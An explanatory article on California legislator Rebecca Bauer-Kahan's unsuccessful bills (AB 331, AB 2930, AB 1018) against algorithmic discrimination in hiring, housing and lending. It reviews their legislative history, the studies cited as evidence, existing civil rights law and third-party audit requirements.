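# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's public case against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, housing and lending

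## What did Bauer-Kahan propose, and what became of her three bills?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly and chairs its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Between 2023 and 2026 she put forward three bills (AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018) against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. None became law. AB 331 died in an Assembly committee. AB 2930 and AB 1018 passed the Assembly, but time ran out before the full Senate voted on either.

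Bauer-Kahan took the principles for her bills from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, according to CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers California politics. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the Blueprint in October 2022, under President Biden. It set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. The Blueprint had no legal force, but her bills would have turned much of it into state law.

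Bauer-Kahan's own reasons appear in the analyses that committee staff write for each hearing. These usually include a passage headed "According to the author", which gives the legislator's view; the rest is the staff's own analysis. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024), she warns that the algorithms "can be prone to unrepresentative datasets, faulty classifications, and flawed design", and that the tools can end up hurting the people they should help. She chaired that committee, so its staff's favourable verdict on the bill carries less weight than an outsider's would.

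### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies to be a warehouse supervisor at a furniture chain. The chain has bought software that scores each CV from 0 to 100, and it interviews only people who score above 60. Her CV scores 48, and she gets a rejection email by the evening.

The software is an automated decision system, or ADS. The last text of AB 1018, on CalMatters' *AB 1018* page, defines an ADS as a computational process that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" to assist or replace human judgement and that materially affects people. The company that built the software is the developer, and the furniture chain, which uses it on applicants, is the deployer. Turning her down is a consequential decision, one that materially affects a person's access to, or terms for, things such as work, housing, credit or health care. In the 2026 text,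 her rejection is also an "adverse outcome", which covers denials, reductions and some offers on materially worse terms than similar people get.

Under AB 2930, one company could be both developer and deployer, because the bill counted as a developer anyone who substantially modified an AI system for use in consequential decisions, even in-house. If the chain retrained the software on its own personnel files, it could take on the developer's duties as well as the deployer's. AB 1018 excluded spreadsheets, calculators, databases and spam filters, so a recruiter who sorted the applicants by years of experience in a spreadsheet would have had no duties under the bill.

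Bauer-Kahan's bills changed how much the software had to influence a decision to be covered. In April 2024, AB 2930 covered only AI tools specifically developed and marketed to make consequential decisions or to be "a controlling factor" in them. Later versions of that bill used the phrase "substantial factor". AB 1018 required only that the system assist a human decision and materially affect people. If a recruiter at the furniture chain read every CV and merely saw the score in the margin, the chain could argue under the April 2024 wording that the recruiter made the decision and the score did not control it. That argument would have been much weaker under AB 1018.

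### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US civil rights law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and software can produce both. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The CV software would do this if it took an applicant's sex as an input and marked women down. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Software that deducts points for gaps in employment, without using applicants' sex as an input, will still reject more women than men if women more often take time out to raise children. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it measures something the job requires.

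Lawyers and auditors often start with a comparison of pass rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women go through the screen, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women pass:

- Men's pass rate: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- Women's pass rate: 30 / 100 = 0.30
- Ratio: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

A long-standing guideline in US employment law treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of disparate impact. This screen's ratio is well below that, and 40 women would have had to pass for it to meet the guideline.

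The ratio is a warning sign but is not conclusive by itself. Sample size matters. If men and women had the same underlying chance of passing, a gap this wide among 200 applicants would turn up less than once in a hundred times. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is again 0.6, but chance alone could easily produce it. Nobody can tell from the ratio why women fail more often, or whether this particular applicant would have passed a fairer screen. She could not calculate the ratio herself, because she knows only her own result. The chain and its supplier hold the rest of the figures, which is why Bauer-Kahan wanted companies to do the testing.

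AB 2930 first defined algorithmic discrimination, her term for the harm, as "unjustified" differential treatment or impacts to which a tool contributes. Amendments later changed "unjustified" to "unlawful" (successive drafts, CalMatters' *AB 2930* page), tying the definition to what civil rights law already forbade.

### AB 331 and AB 2930, 2023–2024

A California bill goes first to one or more policy committees, then to an Appropriations Committee that considers its cost, then to a vote of the full house. If it passes, it goes through the same steps in the other house before it reaches the governor. Many bills fail in the Appropriations Committee, which places expensive ones on a "suspense file" and later decides in a batch which of them will advance.

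AB 331 would have required developers and deployers of "automated decision tools", Bauer-Kahan's term at the time, to assess them for discriminatory effects. It would also have required deployers to notify people when using one on them. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill in 2023, and the full Assembly never voted on it.

She tried again on 15 February 2024 with AB 2930, which kept the core requirements of assessment and notice. As introduced, the bill covered employment, housing, education, health care and parts of the criminal justice system. Later versions also barred a company from using or supplying a tool with a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination until the company had reduced that risk. The bill passed the Assembly, but the Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment. Bauer-Kahan then withdrew it, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San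 Francisco.

On 31 August 2024, the last night of a two-year session, the Senate moved AB 2930 to its inactive file at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg. The inactive file holds bills that are ready for a floor vote but whose backers do not want one yet. Bills can return from it, but unfinished bills lapse when the two-year session ends. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) put the move at around 15 minutes before adjournment. It also credited Bauer-Kahan's efforts with helping to inspire Colorado's law on AI bias, which was already enacted and was the first of its kind in any state.

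### AB 1018, 2025–2026

AB 1018, introduced on 20 February 2025, returned to the wider scope. The original version would have required developers to test their systems and share the results with deployers. Deployers would have had to tell people about the system, let them opt out or appeal, and submit to outside audits. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that backed the bill, described it in *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) as building on her earlier versions and similar to Colorado's act.

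AB 1018 also had more organised backing than AB 2930, which had been Bauer-Kahan's own project, with no outside sponsor. The California arm of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), a large labour union, and the advocacy group TechEquity co-sponsored AB 1018, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018*. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against the bill.

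AB 1018 won every vote it faced in 2025, according to tallies in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*, which tracks the bill's official history, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Body | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 9 | 3 |
| 29 April | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 8 | 3 |
| 23 May | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 10 | 3 |
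| 2 June | Full Assembly | 50 | 16 |
| 15 July | Senate Judiciary Committee | 11 | 2 |
| 29 August | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 2 |

Another 13 Assembly members did not vote on 2 June. This had the same effect as voting no, because a bill of this kind needs a majority of all 80 seats, or 41 votes. AB 1018 passed with 50. In the Senate it needed 21 of 40 votes.

On 12 September 2025, with the legislature about to adjourn for the year, Bauer-Kahan announced that she was pausing AB 1018 until 2026. In the *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from her office, she called the pause a commitment to getting the law right, "not a retreat from our responsibility to protect Californians", and the release cited the need for more talks with interested parties and the governor's office. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that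 the industry's concerns had helped to sink the measure, which is compatible with her account. On 13 September, the Senate placed the bill on the inactive file at the request of Senator Scott Wiener. Because 2025 was the first year of a two-year session, AB 1018 survived there, which AB 2930 could not have done.

Bauer-Kahan also said in that release that AB 1018 had shown "strong support across both houses". The Assembly floor vote supports this. The Senate evidence is limited to two committee votes, in which at most 16 of the 40 senators supported the bill. The number may be lower because some senators sat on both committees. It remained unknown whether a majority of 21 would have voted for it.

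The bill stayed on the inactive file for eleven months. The Senate took it off on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session's final deadline, and amended it the same day. OCBC (2026), a business group in Orange County, acknowledged that the changes had substantially narrowed the bill, but still opposed it. The Senate amended it again on 28 August. By then the official summary of the text no longer included the duty to run impact assessments, the documented tests for bias that had been central to all three bills. It listed instructions from developers to deployers, as well as disclosures and a chance to appeal for people who had suffered an adverse outcome.

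On 30 August the Senate ordered AB 1018 to third reading, the stage at which senators debate a bill and vote on it. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote. Because AB 1018 was amended on 28 August, 31 August, the last day of the session, was practically the only day left to pass it. The Assembly would have had to accept the Senate's changes that same night.

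The Senate let AB 1018 lapse without a recorded vote, so no senator had to take a position on the floor. The bill's official history stops at 30 August. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for 31 August and 1 September, which lists each action on an Assembly bill in either house, has no entries between AB 982 and AB 1099. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)*, from a group that opposed the bill, records that it missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead. On 31 August the Senate did pass another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, AB 2047, on technology to stop 3D printers making guns, by 29 votes to 10.

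The third bill could not carry over into another year, so a fourth attempt would need a new bill in the session that opens on 7 December 2026. As of early December, Bauer-Kahan did not appear to have announced one.

Governor Gavin Newsom did sign a narrower bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", according to *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The bill bars employers from relying on an AI system alone to fire or discipline an employee, and requires a human to review cases where the system was the main evaluator, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, a news report posted by McNerney's office. Those protections are for people who already have a job, so they would not help the applicant whom the furniture chain turned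 away, or someone refused a flat or a mortgage.

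## Which biased decisions does she cite, and what do they show?

Bauer-Kahan's office announced the campaign for AB 1018 in February 2025 with a press release, *Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination*. The press release includes one statistic and two detailed cases, both from health care. The examples from hiring, housing and lending come mostly from committee staff and her allies.

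The statistic is that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, use automated systems in hiring. The release names no source for it. Estimates that define the software more narrowly are lower. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, cite 98.4% for companies that use AI somewhere in hiring. *Automating Discrimination*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, cites 90% for companies that use automated technology to filter or rank candidates at the start. It also reports that at least 407 of the 500, or 81%, screen people with CV scanners, recorded video interviews or video games. These figures show that automated hiring is common among big employers, but they don't measure bias.

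### The hospital algorithm

The better documented of her two cases comes from a study in *Science*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, but insurers already record costs, so the developer trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.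 All of them had insurance, and the researchers point to other likely causes, such as trouble getting to a doctor and distrust of the health system. Because less spending meant a lower score, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' scores with their health, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the line for sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

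The press release says that Black patients "were denied access to high-risk care" as a result. This slightly overstates the effect, because doctors could also enrol patients who scored above the 55th percentile. In practice, the doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

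The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. When the developer and the researchers changed the target from cost to a mixture of cost and health, the bias fell by 84%.

### Arkansas, and what carries over from health care

The other case concerns software that set home care hours for disabled people in Arkansas. According to Bauer-Kahan's office, it cut some people's hours drastically, and some of them ended up in hospital. A lawsuit later traced wrongful cuts to errors in how the algorithm assessed people with certain disabilities.

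This is evidence of error more than of discrimination. Disability is a protected trait, so a mistake that affects only people with certain disabilities might support a discrimination claim, but the release does not include one. The difference matters for testing because comparing pass rates between groups can miss a mistake that harms a few people in every group, whereas checking the software's results against the right answers should find it. The April 2025 version of AB 1018 would have required developers to document both accuracy and disparate impacts, according to the committee's analysis of the bill.

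Software trained on a convenient measure reproduces whatever bias the measure contains, in hiring, housing and lending as in the hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which are affected by race and gender bias, and that credit scores reflect unequal employment and pay. If managers at the furniture chain had underrated women, software trained on their ratings could score women lower even without using applicants' sex.

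The size of the bias in the hospital case does not carry over to hiring, housing or lending, where outsiders would also find bias harder to measure. The researchers could look up the health of the patients the hospital had passed over, but employers never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and landlords never learn whether rejected tenants would have paid the rent. A lender can also defend an unequal result more easily, because in predicting default it predicts roughly what it cares about, whereas the hospital predicted cost when it cared about need.

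### Hiring: Amazon, and newer tests of language models

Bauer-Kahan's release says that past cases show discrimination in hiring, but it names none. Committee staff cited the best-known case, Amazon's abandoned CV software, in their analyses of AB 2930 and AB 1018.

In the early 2010s Amazon tried to rate job applicants automatically. It trained the software on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and the software learned to prefer men. According to *Automating Discrimination*, it rejected graduates of all-women's colleges and people whose CVs mentioned a women's football team or chess championship. It also recommended some people who were not qualified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that Amazon decided against using it in 2015.

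The Amazon case is more than ten years old and concerns a tool the company abandoned, but it shows how software can infer an applicant's sex from other words on a CV. It supports the bills in that Amazon found the problem by examining its own software, as Bauer-Kahan wanted every developer to do. It also weakens the argument for them, because Amazon did so without a law requiring it.

Some hiring software works badly. The AB 1018 analysis cites the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who got consistently high scores from one hiring tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

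More recent evidence concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which some hiring products now include. In an experiment reported in April 2025, Wilson and Caliskan used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names on the same CVs, each distinctive of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, and always used the surname Williams. Three openly available models then scored how closely each CV matched each job description. The researchers checked whether any group appeared too often in the top 10%. Each comparison between groups took 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation.

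| Names compared | Tests favouring the first group | No significant difference | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 51.9% | 37.0% | 11.1% |
| White and Black | 85.1% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 18.5% | 14.8% |

Black men's names did worst, but the bias did not always run in the expected direction. Women's names did better than men's in three of the 27 tests, and Black names did better than white ones in a small minority.

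Part of the racial gap may come from how rare the names are. To match the US population, the researchers chose white names that were about five and a half times as common in written text as the Black men's names. A model might rate a CV as a weaker match because the name on it is unusual, though the applicant would still lose out. Rarity does not explain why Black women's names did better than Black men's, because the two sets were about equally common.

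The experiment tested models that anyone can download, not the products that employers buy, which vendors rarely let researchers examine. Models also change quickly, and different ones could be biased in different directions. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence that a name alone can change an applicant's ranking, but weak evidence of how much bias a Californian applicant faces at the end of 2026, or whom it favours.

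### Lending: the mortgage study and the "twice as likely" claim

For lending, committee staff relied in 2024 and 2025 on an investigation by The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) explains the method. The Markup selected about 2.4 million applications from the 2019 federal mortgage records, all for ordinary home purchases without government insurance. It used a regression with 17 variables to compare applicants of different races who had similar incomes, loan amounts, debts relative to income and loans relative to the value of the property.

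Black applicants came out as 1.8 times as likely to be refused as similar white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native Americans, 1.5 for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 1.4 for Latinos. Strictly, regressions of this type give ratios of odds, meaning the chance of refusal divided by the chance of approval. Suppose lenders refuse 10% of white applicants with a certain profile:

- White applicants' odds of refusal: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111
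- Black applicants' odds: 1.8 × 0.111 = 0.20
- Black applicants' chance of refusal: 0.20 / 1.20 = 16.7%

On these figures, Black applicants would be about 1.7 times as likely to be refused, which is still a large gap.

The Mortgage Bankers Association raised a more serious objection in its *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, that the study ignored credit scores and credit history. It did, because the federal government removes credit scores from the public data. The omission matters because, according to Martinez, the median score among applicants for one common type of mortgage was 35 points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. Without credit scores, the study could not establish the committee staff's claim that the applicants "looked almost exactly the same on paper" except for race.

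Economists with access to the confidential data have since tested the objection, and it largely holds. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) studied applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After accounting for credit scores and other risks, the economists found a gap of about two percentage points, and they attribute at least some of it to risks that even their data didn't cover. If lenders refused 8% of white applicants with a given profile, a two-point gap would mean they refused 10% of similar Black applicants, a rate 1.25 times as high. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) also found that the gaps shrank when they accounted for creditworthiness, but judged the remaining gaps "economically meaningful".

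The Markup also did not isolate the effect of software. Loan officers officially make the decisions, as CBS News pointed out, and the public data omit what the automated underwriting system recommended. Bhutta and colleagues could see those recommendations. The government-backed systems are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, yet they approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often, largely because those applicants had lower credit scores and higher debts. Lenders often then applied stricter standards of their own. This looks more like a possible disparate impact than disparate treatment, and Bhutta and colleagues did not try to determine whether the impact was justified.

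Bauer-Kahan's allies made a bolder claim. EPIC's *AB 1018 Letter of Support* (2025), which many organisations signed, refers to banks whose lending models were "twice as likely to deny Black applicants" as white applicants with the same financial profile. The claim most likely comes from an investigation by The Markup, which described its figure of 1.8 as "nearly twice as likely". TechEquity, a co-sponsor of AB 1018, links to that investigation in its letter on another bill, *SB 69 Letter of Support* (2025). If that is the source, EPIC's letter rounded the number up, attributed lenders' decisions to "lending models", and treated applicants as financially identical although nobody had compared their credit scores.

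People can measure fairness in ways that conflict, so better data would not end every dispute. Committee staff also cite COMPAS, software that courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

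The same conflict can arise with loans. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants in one group would default, and 20 of 100 in another. The software flags 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and three-quarters of those flagged in each group would default. A refusal is then equally well founded in both groups, but the lender wrongly refuses 10 of the 60 reliable borrowers in the first group (17%) and only 5 of the 80 in the second (6%). Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that software cannot meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal default rates.

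### Housing: tenant-screening scores

Staff added a housing example in 2025. The AB 1018 analysis cites a 2022 ProPublica article and describes companies that gather applicants' criminal records, eviction filings, medical debts and student loans, and turn them into a score or a yes-or-no recommendation for the landlord. One of them, RealPage, advertised in 2019 that its software could assess an applicant's "willingness to pay rent" as well as their ability to pay. Several state attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, warned federal regulators in 2023 that such algorithms could be inaccurate and have a discriminatory impact.

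The risk is plausible, since a group that has faced more evictions or arrests will tend to get lower scores. But the analysis doesn't compare scores or refusals by race, or measure how well the scores predict unpaid rent. Bauer-Kahan most often argues her case on hiring, housing and lending, and the evidence here is weakest for housing.

### Is software more opaque than a person?

Bauer-Kahan accepts that people also make biased decisions. "Bias is embedded in the decisions made about our lives," she said in April 2024, according to Contra Costa News, a local news site. "The difference with AI is that it's completely opaque." In their statement in the AB 1018 analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued instead that automated decisions can be "more transparent and traceable than the exercise of human discretion", and that human bias is often harder to detect.

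The experiments support the Chamber on what testing can achieve. Wilson and Caliskan ran nearly 40,000 comparisons on each model, changing the names but not the CVs. Researchers can also send employers matched applications under different names, but a recruiter who received thousands of them would notice. In the hospital case, the researchers found the exact cause of the bias and helped to remove most of it by changing what the software predicted. Nobody can correct a manager's prejudice so precisely. Enough test cases will reveal a gap between groups even in a "black box" model, whose workings its developers cannot explain.

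All of this depends on access to the algorithms, and Bauer-Kahan's argument is stronger here. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that their access was unusual because companies tend to keep widely used algorithms secret, so outsiders can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. The developer of COMPAS does not publish how it calculates its scores, and the woman whom the furniture chain turned down has only her rejection email.

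"Completely opaque" is therefore true for the applicant but not for the company that owns the software. The Chamber's coalition said that many companies already run impact assessments. It also asked legislators to replace AB 1018's outside audits with self-assessment and to delete all of the bill's notices to the people affected, which would have let the companies decide how much anyone else could see.

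## Why does she say existing civil rights law is not enough, and what would notice and audits add?

California law already forbids most of the discrimination that Bauer-Kahan's bills targeted. She argues that people cannot use the law against software they don't know about. In her statement in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), she says that the software's role in a decision is "hidden from consumers" and that they should have a right to know about it.

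Committee staff and her allies make the fuller argument. Civil rights enforcement usually begins after the harm, when someone complains, and people who don't know that software was used to evaluate them have little reason to complain. Testing would come before the harm, and notice would let people know to ask about the software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that the bill "does not change how anti-discrimination laws work" but adds a written record that people could use in lawsuits.

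### What the law already covers

The Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) covers jobs and housing, including home loans. It forbids both disparate treatment and disparate impact, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The Unruh Civil Rights Act covers businesses' dealings with customers and usually requires proof of intent. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter from the coalition against the bill, cites a 1991 California Supreme Court ruling for the intent requirement and notes an exception for some disability claims. If software turned down more women than men for car loans, a woman suing under the Unruh Act could use the gap as evidence that the lender meant to discriminate, but the gap alone would rarely win her case.

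Federal law gives rejected borrowers more information than rejected job applicants get. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal or tell them they can request those reasons. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and applicants can get a free copy and dispute errors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to landlords and employers who use background reports. Neither act entitles applicants to know how often the lender refuses people of another race or sex.

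Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not change FEHA, but it left more enforcement to the states and private lawsuits.

### What a lawsuit can reach

If the furniture chain's software screens out women without good reason, the woman it turned away has a claim under FEHA. Before suing, she would have to file a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department, and nothing in her rejection email suggests that she should. Even if she guessed that software was responsible, she would need enough facts to keep her lawsuit from being dismissed before a court made the chain hand over its figures.

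The Chamber's coalition says existing law is enough because it is "rights-based and not technology-specific". It offered to sponsor a bill confirming that algorithmic discrimination is discrimination. Two lawsuits support the coalition's view of what the law covers, but they also show that using the law depends heavily on what the affected person knows.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, and that one rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40 across the country. Mobley first sued in February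 2023, but neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, which it denies. He at least knew whom to sue, because he had applied through Workday's platform.

In the SafeRent case, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a government voucher, applied for a flat in 2021. The management company told her that a screening service had turned her down and that she could not appeal. She and others sued the service's provider, SafeRent, arguing that its scores relied on credit history, ignored the vouchers and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an outside body validated the scores. The court approved the settlement in November 2024.

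Louis's lawsuit therefore won an independent check much like the ones Bauer-Kahan wanted, but it came more than three years after the rejection and bound only one company. Louis also had an advantage over the woman in the furniture chain example, because the landlord's agent told Louis that a screening service had made the decision.

### The same applicant under AB 1018

The version of AB 1018 that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 15 July 2025 combined testing, outside audits, notices, an opt-out and appeals. Bauer-Kahan had already agreed to drop some of these, but this version best shows what she wanted.

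The developer would have tested the CV software before selling it, or by 1 January 2027 if it was on the market before 2026. It would have repeated the test at least once a year and after any major change. For each use it approved, such as screening applicants for warehouse jobs, the developer would have recorded how accurate the software should be, whether the software was meant to treat protected groups differently, and whether it was likely to have a disparate impact. An independent auditor would have checked that the developer had done all this. The furniture chain would have received the results, with trade secrets removed, and the public would have seen a summary of the auditor's comments.

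A bad test result would not have stopped a developer from selling its software. If the test showed women passing at 0.6 times the rate of men, the developer would have had to record this and pass it on. Assembly committee staff expected the record to deter companies, because a company that knew of a large, unjustified gap and used the software anyway would be easier to sue. The bill therefore still relied on existing civil rights law to punish the discrimination that testing uncovered.

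Before making its decision, the chain would have told the applicant that it was using the software, which of her characteristics the software considered, where her data came from and whether a person would review the result. She could then have asked the chain not to use the software on her. Within five days of the decision she would have received a second notice, with a chance to correct her data and appeal.

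Suppose the software had misread a date on her CV and recorded a six-month gap in employment as six years. The notices could have helped her find the mistake and get it corrected. They covered only her own case, so they would not have shown how many women the software rejected. The test results would have covered this, but she would have seen at most a summary. The Attorney General could have demanded the full document within 30 days, but the bill exempted it from public records requests. If she sued under FEHA, her lawyer would have known the document existed and could have asked the court for it, though the chain might have argued legal privilege protected it.

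The chain itself would have needed an outside audit if its use of the software affected more than 6,000 people in three years, or about 39 a week. A chain with 50 applicants a week would have reached 7,800, while a landlord with a few dozen flats would have stayed far below the threshold. The auditor would have compared the software's real results with the developer's predictions and looked for disparate impacts. This matters because software that passes its tests can behave differently on one employer's applicants. But the first audit was not due until the end of 2029, so someone rejected in early 2027 might have waited almost three years for it.

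She could not have sued under AB 1018 if the chain ignored these duties. Lawsuits could have come only from the Attorney General, local prosecutors and other government lawyers, the Civil Rights Department and, for jobs, the Labor Commissioner. A court could have ordered the chain to comply and fined it up to $25,000 per violation. If a company was late in handing over a test the Attorney General had requested, each further day of using the software would have counted as another violation, so ten days could have cost up to $250,000.

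### How the earlier bills differed

AB 2930 was stricter in some ways. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, before the Senate narrowed the bill to employment.

| | AB 2930, June 2024 | AB 1018, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular testing | By developer and deployer | By developer |
| Outside audits | None | Developers, and deployers above 6,000 people in three years |
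| If testing finds a risk of discrimination | No sale or use until the company reduces it | Developer records it and informs deployers |
| Small deployers | Under 55 employees exempt from testing, unless the tool affected more than 999 people in a year | No exemption by number of employees |
| Opt-out | Only if the tool alone decides and an alternative is technically feasible | Generally available, with exceptions |
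| After the decision | Explanation and correction | Explanation, correction and appeal |
| Time to fix a violation | 45 days | None |
| $25,000 civil penalty | Only for algorithmic discrimination | For any violation |

AB 331 was substantially similar to AB 2930, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. One version would have stopped cities and counties from making their own rules on impact assessments, a provision the Chamber's coalition wanted restored in AB 1018.

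AB 1018 replaced AB 2930's ban with a required record because testing for "unlawful" discrimination, as AB 2930 required, meant writing a legal opinion that could be used against the company. AB 1018 instead required facts, and defined a disparate impact simply as a differential effect on a protected group. The Chamber's coalition objected that this was broader than the legal meaning. For example, a test that favours people with a forklift licence might pass fewer women and still be lawful if the job involves driving one. An assessment could therefore report a disparate impact where none exists under the law, which the coalition called misleading.

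The bill addressed this objection by limiting its definitions to compliance work, so they did not change any civil rights claim. Under the April 2025 version, developers could also have explained the licence when answering whether each disparate impact was necessary. A more neutral term, such as "difference in results", would have met much of the objection.

### Lenders, notices and appeals

Credit unions and other lenders complained that AB 1018 repeated duties they already had under federal law, which required them to explain refusals and let people dispute the data. They also said appeals would require manual underwriting, which mortgage lenders had not regularly used for almost thirty years. They asked for an exemption from the whole bill.

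The lenders had a good case that the notices were duplicative, since they overlapped heavily with federal law. But Bauer-Kahan's concession left the notices in place. She agreed instead to exempt financial institutions that develop and use their own systems from the developer's duties, which include testing. That removed the comparison between groups, which the federal notices don't provide. An outside company that sold lending software would still have had to test it, unless it too came under the federal law on financial institutions.

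The Chamber's coalition gave the example of a staffing agency that searches a database of thousands of CVs for one temporary job. The agency cannot warn people before it searches. It would then owe a personal notice and a chance to appeal to everyone it passed over, including some who never knew about the job. The coalition also argued that opt-outs would send people back to human decision-makers, who may be more biased. If some groups opted out more than others, software that keeps learning from its users would have less representative data.

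Committee staff replied that awkward cases called for exceptions, not for deleting every notice. The staffing example shows that the duty was too broad, but it has little bearing on someone who applied for a particular job and was rejected. The coalition itself suggested general notices, such as a pop-up on an agency's website. Bauer-Kahan agreed that the notice given before a decision could be general, and she gave up the opt-out. The applicant would still learn from a general notice that the chain uses software, but not what the software does with her data.

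Appeals were harder to defend, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged. Once the chain has hired someone else as its warehouse supervisor, it cannot easily give the applicant the job. The bill let companies reject an appeal if they explained why. An appeal helps a borrower more, because a lender can reconsider one loan without taking away someone else's.

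### Would there be enough auditors?

The Chamber's coalition wanted companies to assess themselves. It said few firms, perhaps only one, could do the audits AB 1018 required, so a mandate would let them charge whatever they liked. It also complained that auditors would see valuable secrets without having to meet professional standards or face liability for bad work.

The July version addressed the last point by letting public lawyers sue auditors as well. To address the shortage, Bauer-Kahan agreed to delay developers' audits until 2030 and drop deployers' audits, which was more than the complaint about timing required. Self-assessment would have been cheaper, but the company with the most to lose from a bad result would have run and judged its own test.

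Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

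The New York State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, was more damaging. The city agency in charge had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years.

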